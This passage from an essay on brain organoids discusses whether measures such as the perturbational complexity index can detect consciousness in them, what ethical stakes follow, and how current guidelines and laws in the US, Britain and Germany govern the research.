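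The formula can also mislead when the tissue hardly responds. Suppose that 64 electrodes record for 300 milliseconds, with one entry per electrode per millisecond, giving a grid of 19,200 entries. If a statistical false alarm produces a single 1 and every other entry is 0, there are only 3 phrases, but H is so small that the formula gives a PCI of about 2.7. This is nearly nine times the human cut-off, even though the organoid did not respond. Researchers would have to discard any recording with too little significant activity before calculating a score.

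The number and spacing of the electrodes would also affect the score. If the electrodes are very close together, neighbouring ones record the same cells, so their rows of data repeat one another and the score falls. If they are far apart, they miss much of the response. Two laboratories could therefore give the same organoid different scores without either making a mistake.

### Controls

Some of these problems have technical solutions. An electrode with no tissue on it would show how much of the score comes from the equipment, much as *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals* compared a channel over the brain with a control channel. Drugs that block glutamate receptors should stop the response from spreading, so if the score stays high with them present, something is wrong with the measurement. Testing neurospheres and flat cultures would show whether the score depends on the organoid's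 structure or any cultured neurons would produce a similar one.

The most obvious control is an anaesthetic, since PCI falls in people given propofol. But *Anesthetic-induced neurodevelopmental changes with region-specific responses to propofol in forebrain organoids* found that propofol increased firing in cortical organoids. That study looked at how the drug affects development, so the increase may reflect changes in how the neurons matured rather than the drug's immediate effect. Propofol also might not act as an anaesthetic in such young tissue, because it works largely by strengthening the inhibitory effect of GABA, and Frohlich notes in his essay that GABA can excite some neurons in newborns.

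Even if propofol lowered an organoid's score, the drop would show only that the drug disrupts the network, much like diazepam's effect on theta waves.

### Why the cut-off does not carry over

Researchers set the cut-off of 0.31 on whole human brains, using people whose state they could judge from behaviour or later reports. It does not necessarily separate experience from its absence in other systems. The theories that might replace it have the same problem. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all the credible ones rest on data from neurotypical adults who can report their experiences.

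Researchers could try to set a new cut-off by recording from an organoid-sized patch of a mouse's cortex while the mouse is awake and again under anaesthesia. This would account for the differences in size and electrodes, but it would not solve the main problem. The patch might score high while the mouse is awake, but presumably the mouse is conscious, not the patch. An organoid with the same score would resemble part of a conscious brain, and nobody knows whether such a part could be conscious by itself.

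Frohlich and Bayne have a partial answer for infants. They accept that no single marker carries over reliably from adults, so they look for several that emerge at about the same age. One is a response to a break in a pattern across many sequences of sounds. By contrast, the brain can detect an odd sound within one sequence unconsciously. Another marker is the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears. When more varied markers appear together, the conclusion depends less on any one of them.

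This approach gives little help with organoids. Most of the markers need working senses or networks that span the whole brain, so an organoid will lack them whether or not it is conscious. By Frohlich and Bayne's rule, a missing marker counts against consciousness only if conscious beings nearly always have it. A researcher could deliver patterns of electrical pulses in place of sounds and look for a response to a break in the longer pattern, but that would still provide only one marker rather than a cluster. Infants also have an advantage as subjects because they belong to a species whose adults are known to be conscious, and they normally grow into such adults. An organoid will never reach a stage at which researchers could use it to confirm or correct an earlier result.

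A high score that held up under all the controls would be good evidence that the organoid's parts influence one another while still doing different things. It would also remove one reason for thinking the tissue could not be conscious. How much more likely it would make it that the organoid has experiences depends on whether this kind of complexity is enough for consciousness or is only something that conscious human brains have, and the human data are consistent with both.

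A low score would be somewhat more informative, if the pulse was strong enough and the electrodes covered most of the tissue. It would mean the organoid responds to stimulation as human brains do in deep sleep or under propofol, with activity that stays local or is much the same everywhere. Together with the organoid's small size and lack of senses, that would be a fair reason to think it unconscious. A low score would be weaker evidence if the organoid had reached the developmental stage of a late fetus, because in Frohlich's recordings the complexity of the response fell during the months when he thinks consciousness may begin.

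## The ethical stakes for organoid research

Frohlich comes closest to the ethics of organoids in his essay on infants, which never mentions organoids. He notes that the surgeons who operated on infants without anaesthesia had a reason, since general anaesthesia can cause breathing problems in infants. He thinks they either gave that risk too much weight or ignored the infants' suffering altogether. Organoid research involves a similar choice between a possible harm and the drawbacks of preventing it, although this comparison is an inference and not Frohlich's. Unlike an infant, an organoid cannot cry or pull away, so an ordinary experiment would give no sign if it were suffering.

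### Why experience matters morally

Most people think it wrong to make anything suffer without a good reason. This isn't a concern for skin cells in a dish, because nothing feels bad to them. If things could feel bad to an organoid, the researchers who grew it would have a duty towards it. Their duty would arguably be stronger than a bystander's, since they created it and control what happens to it. For this reason, Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu, in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, hold that an organoid could have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, only once it begins to have experiences.

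Experience may not be enough for suffering, though. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026, uses "sentience" for the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. A being could in principle be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. Frohlich suggests that an early fetus, if conscious at all, may have an experience with no content, and it is hard to see how such an experience could be painful.

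The brain also has no pain receptors, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of patients who are awake. Koplin and Savulescu accept that organoids might be unable to feel pain for this reason. But they point out that the meninges, the membranes around the brain, do have pain receptors and might develop in organoids too. They add that an organoid might suffer in ways other than pain, such as from sensory deprivation.

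They are right that there are other ways to suffer, but sensory deprivation is a doubtful example. People find it distressing partly because they are used to seeing and hearing, and an organoid has never done either. Phantom limb pain is a better reason for caution. People can feel pain in an arm they no longer have, so the brain can evidently produce pain without receptors in the place that hurts.

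New kinds of organoid may make the point about receptors obsolete. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a recent "assembloid", the term for organoids joined together, with four parts that model sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. Researchers use it to study how signals about touch and pain travel from the body to the brain. Because this assembloid has a pain pathway, nobody can cite the lack of one to dismiss the worry that it feels pain, though having the pathway does not mean that it does.

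### How likely organoid experience is

Kosik argued in his 2024 article that organoids meet no operational definition of consciousness, meaning one that researchers could apply by checking for particular features. He considers the lack of sensory input and motor output a "fatal flaw" in the case for organoid consciousness, even if an organoid's networks are ready to encode experience.

Many of his colleagues agree. More than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar, California, in November 2025 to discuss how to oversee the field. Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the meeting's report, gives several reasons why current organoids are unlikely to be sentient. They lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers think mammals need for consciousness. They also have no internal environment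 to regulate, such as a body temperature or a supply of energy. One participant argued that nervous systems evolved to represent the world so that animals could act in it, which requires far more than an organoid has.

The panellists at Asilomar unanimously agreed that organoids are not conscious, according to The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*. But they relied on definitions of consciousness that involved forming and keeping memories. Patients who respond under anaesthesia and then forget it would not count as conscious under such a definition, so the panel's agreement is weaker evidence that organoids lack experience than it sounds.

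Tim Bayne, Frohlich's co-author on infant consciousness, has become more sceptical about organoid consciousness. In 2020, he and his colleagues left open whether an organoid could be an island of awareness. Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that consciousness depends on embodiment, which counts against consciousness in any organoid without sensory input or motor output. They still accept that some types of organoid call for caution. Whether Frohlich shares this view is unknown.

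Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, call such dismissals premature. They limit their claim to assembloids and "unguided" organoids, which develop several brain regions at once, and exclude organoids that model a single region. They argue mainly that these organoids consist of human brain cells carrying out the genetic programme that normally leads to consciousness. Researchers value organoids because they reproduce the brain's development, so Wood and colleagues think it inconsistent to assume, without a specific reason, that organoids will never reproduce consciousness. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics.

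They compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which start beating on their own once they are mature enough. The comparison can support either side. Heart muscle cells can beat in a dish, but pumping blood requires chambers, valves and vessels in the right arrangement. If consciousness is like beating, mature human neurons in a large enough network might produce it on their own. If it is more like pumping, an organoid could have all the right cells and still never be conscious. A model can also be useful without doing everything the original does. A heart organoid, for example, is useful even though it doesn't pump blood.

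Wood and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the barriers may be temporary. Laboratories are working on blood vessels for organoids and have added microglia, the brain's immune cells, which most organoids lack. Anyone who is confident that organoids aren't conscious only because they are small and simple should become less confident as they grow. Kosik could accept this, since he said only that organoids are not conscious *yet*. The disagreement is over how soon that could change and whether anyone should prepare for it now.

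Participants at Asilomar also compared organoids with honeybees. According to Stanford, today's organoids can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. The comparison shows that an organoid's size does not rule out experience, but it is weak evidence that organoids have any. A bee's neurons form an organised brain that guides flight and foraging, and researchers think bees may be sentient largely because of how they behave.

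### How the answer depends on the theory

In *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (2023), Owen, Hudetz and four colleagues ask what three theories of consciousness imply for organoids. The theories disagree about what a brain needs to be conscious, so the same organoid can meet one theory's requirements but not another's.

According to the temporal circuit hypothesis, a conscious brain keeps cycling through a sequence of large-scale activity patterns. Some patterns involve networks for attending to the outside world, and others involve networks that are more active when the mind wanders. A ball of cortex-like tissue has neither kind of network, so on this theory it should not be conscious.

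According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when neurons with long connections broadcast it across the brain, so that systems for memory, planning and speech can all use it. Wood and colleagues think that organoids already broadcast in this way to some extent, which seems generous. Nearly every active electrode in the San Diego recordings picked up the bursts, but widespread activity, which also occurs in epileptic seizures, is a broadcast only if it carries information that other parts of the system can use. An assembloid whose regions did different jobs and exchanged signals would be a better candidate.

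Integrated information theory is the most favourable to the idea that organoids are conscious. It equates consciousness with integrated information (Φ, or phi), roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. The theory sets no minimum number of neurons, so a very simple system could have a trace of experience. An organoid might therefore already be slightly conscious, and so might a flat layer of cultured neurons, which few people worry about.

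Better recordings alone would not settle whether organoids are conscious, because the theories disagree about which features of a recording matter. Someone who gives each theory some credence should probably think today's organoids are unlikely to be conscious, but should not rule it out. The probability should be higher for assembloids, since all three theories give some importance to how parts of a system interact.

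In Undark (2025), Matthew Owen, the philosopher who led the 2023 paper, also raised the more basic question of whether patterns of brain activity are conscious at all, or only the whole subject they belong to. Some sceptics say that only the whole subject is conscious, and that calling a piece of brain tissue conscious is a mistake, like saying that a leg goes for a walk. If they are right, an organoid on its own could not be conscious however complex it became. But the same reasoning seems to imply that a person's brain, if kept alive and active outside the body, would not be conscious either, which many people would find hard to accept.

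### The cost of being wrong

If organoids can suffer and researchers treat them as mere tissue, the harm could be large. Hundreds of laboratories work with them, a single study may use many, and researchers have kept the oldest known ones alive for five years. The mistake could also last a long time, because nothing an organoid does would alert anyone to it.

The opposite mistake, restricting research on tissue that feels nothing, would harm patients. For example, in assembloids carrying Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain, researchers saw neurons fail to migrate normally, which they could not have watched in a fetus. They then found a drug that restored normal migration in the assembloids. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the drug is in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials. Other teams have used organoids to study the Zika virus,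 the aggressive brain cancer glioblastoma, and existing drugs that might help with Alzheimer's disease. At Asilomar, advocates for people with conditions such as Rett syndrome and severe autism said they did not want the research to slow down, and they wanted oversight good enough to prevent a scandal that might stop it.

Researchers could also use fewer animals if they tested drugs on organoids first and ruled out the less promising ones. The British government included organoids in its 2025 strategy for replacing animals in science. A rule that sent researchers back to mice would protect tissue that probably feels nothing while harming animals that almost certainly can feel.

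Organoids spare fewer animals than they appear to, though. Many laboratories grow them in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. One mouse yields about 6.3 millilitres, enough for 64 to 192 organoids. Researchers also transplant human organoids into animals' brains, which may increase the demand for animals.

The host in these transplants, usually a rat or a mouse, is already conscious, so the ethical question is instead whether human tissue changes what the animal feels. The tissue gains a blood supply and, through the host, sensory input. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely describes human cells firing when someone tickles a rat's whiskers. The animal might feel pain or distress in new ways that its keepers do not recognise. But it can at least behave abnormally, and researchers can stop the experiment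 if it does.

For organoids in a dish, light precautions are more reasonable than bans. Keeping records and asking a committee to review unusual experiments would do little harm if organoids turn out to feel nothing. Banning large classes of experiments would do a great deal of harm in that case, and the current evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

### Proposed safeguards and their triggers

Koplin and Savulescu would apply ordinary stem-cell rules until organoids become conscious, and restrict research after that. This requires deciding when an organoid has become conscious, and no test for consciousness has been shown to work on one. Instead, they suggest going by the stage of fetal development the organoid has reached.

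Some aspects of an organoid's development can be more advanced than others. According to Wood and colleagues, the gene activity of some organoids already resembles that of a fetal brain 24 weeks after conception. Doctors usually count pregnancy from about two weeks before conception, so this corresponds to roughly 26 weeks of pregnancy, Frohlich's earliest date for experience. But Frohlich bases that date on the link between thalamus and cortex, which an organoid without a thalamus lacks regardless of its gene activity. A rule based on gene activity alone could therefore restrict much harmless research.

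Lavazza would act earlier, arguing that organoids may eventually experience basic sensations such as pain, and that this possibility is already reason enough to consider their moral status and what limits to place on research. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning have suggested bringing organoids under the laws that protect research animals. They and others later assessed the evidence for sentience in crabs, octopuses and related animals against eight neural and behavioural criteria, and their work influenced Britain's decision to protect these animals by law. This approach would only partly work for organoids, because they have no behaviour to assess.

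The participants at Asilomar proposed regular monitoring, in which researchers would compare organoids with simple animals thought to be sentient and watch for features such as sustained rhythms or responses to stimuli. Certain combinations of size, complexity and function, which the participants did not specify, would trigger a compulsory ethical review. Sustained rhythms would be a poor test of consciousness, given how misleading slow waves are in people, but they could still be a reason for review, since a false alarm would waste only some time.

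The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests triggers that depend on the experiment as well as the tissue. Possible triggers include connecting an organoid to a computer that lets it interact with its surroundings and trying to reproduce responses to pain. This is probably the most practical proposal, because a committee can see from a research plan what the scientists intend to do, without first deciding whether the organoid is conscious.

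### What the rules require in 2026

The main international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) and are not law. ISSCR (2025) updated only the section on embryo models, so the rules for organoids are still those of 2021. Under ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), organoids in a dish fall into Category 1A. A laboratory's usual committees assess the work, but it does not need specialised ethical review. ISSCR's stated reason is that nothing in the biology of organoids so far points to consciousness, pain or similar concerns. Under the guidelines, researchers should stay alert as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories combine them, but there is no set threshold for review.

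The rules are much stricter for models of whole embryos, which need specialised review and a limit on how long researchers may grow them. Organoids have no time limit. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who worked on the organoid guidelines, told Hamilton (2025) that the group had taken a wait-and-see approach when the need for oversight seemed less pressing.

For transplants into the brains of animals after birth, the ISSCR requires review by an animal research committee with added expertise in stem cells or developmental biology. Researchers should run small pilot studies first and monitor the animals for unexpected changes. Transplants into animal embryos or fetuses that will develop in a womb also need this specialised review, and researchers may not use apes as hosts.

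In the United States, one kind of committee reviews research on people and another reviews research on animals. Greely points out that organoids are neither people nor animals, so neither kind of committee covers them. Some universities have stem-cell committees that can consider the ethical issues, but Stanford describes them as responding to individual proposals, with no way to track the whole field. In Germany, the national academy of sciences concluded in 2022 that organoids raised no immediate ethical or legal concerns, because it did not expect them to become conscious in the foreseeable future.

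British law has a similar gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers donated cells but excludes material created outside the body, so it does not cover organoids grown from those cells. The law on embryo research stops applying once scientists take an embryo apart to make stem cells. Only transplanting organoids into protected animals clearly requires a Home Office licence.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers a new law premature because it sees no sign that current organoids can feel. It recommends instead that research institutions, including companies, keep a record of every organoid project. It also wants funders, regulators and scientists to agree on what sentience means for organoids and which features might indicate it. According to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026), attendees at a July 2026 meeting agreed to form an alliance to write guidance on these questions.

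Including companies matters because some of the experiments most likely to raise concern are commercial. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to living neural tissue for about $1,000 a month. Customers can upload code that stimulates the tissue, and they do not have to say what they are using it for. Hyun told Zimmer (2025) he worries that large arrays of organoids in biological computers might spontaneously develop some features of a human brain.
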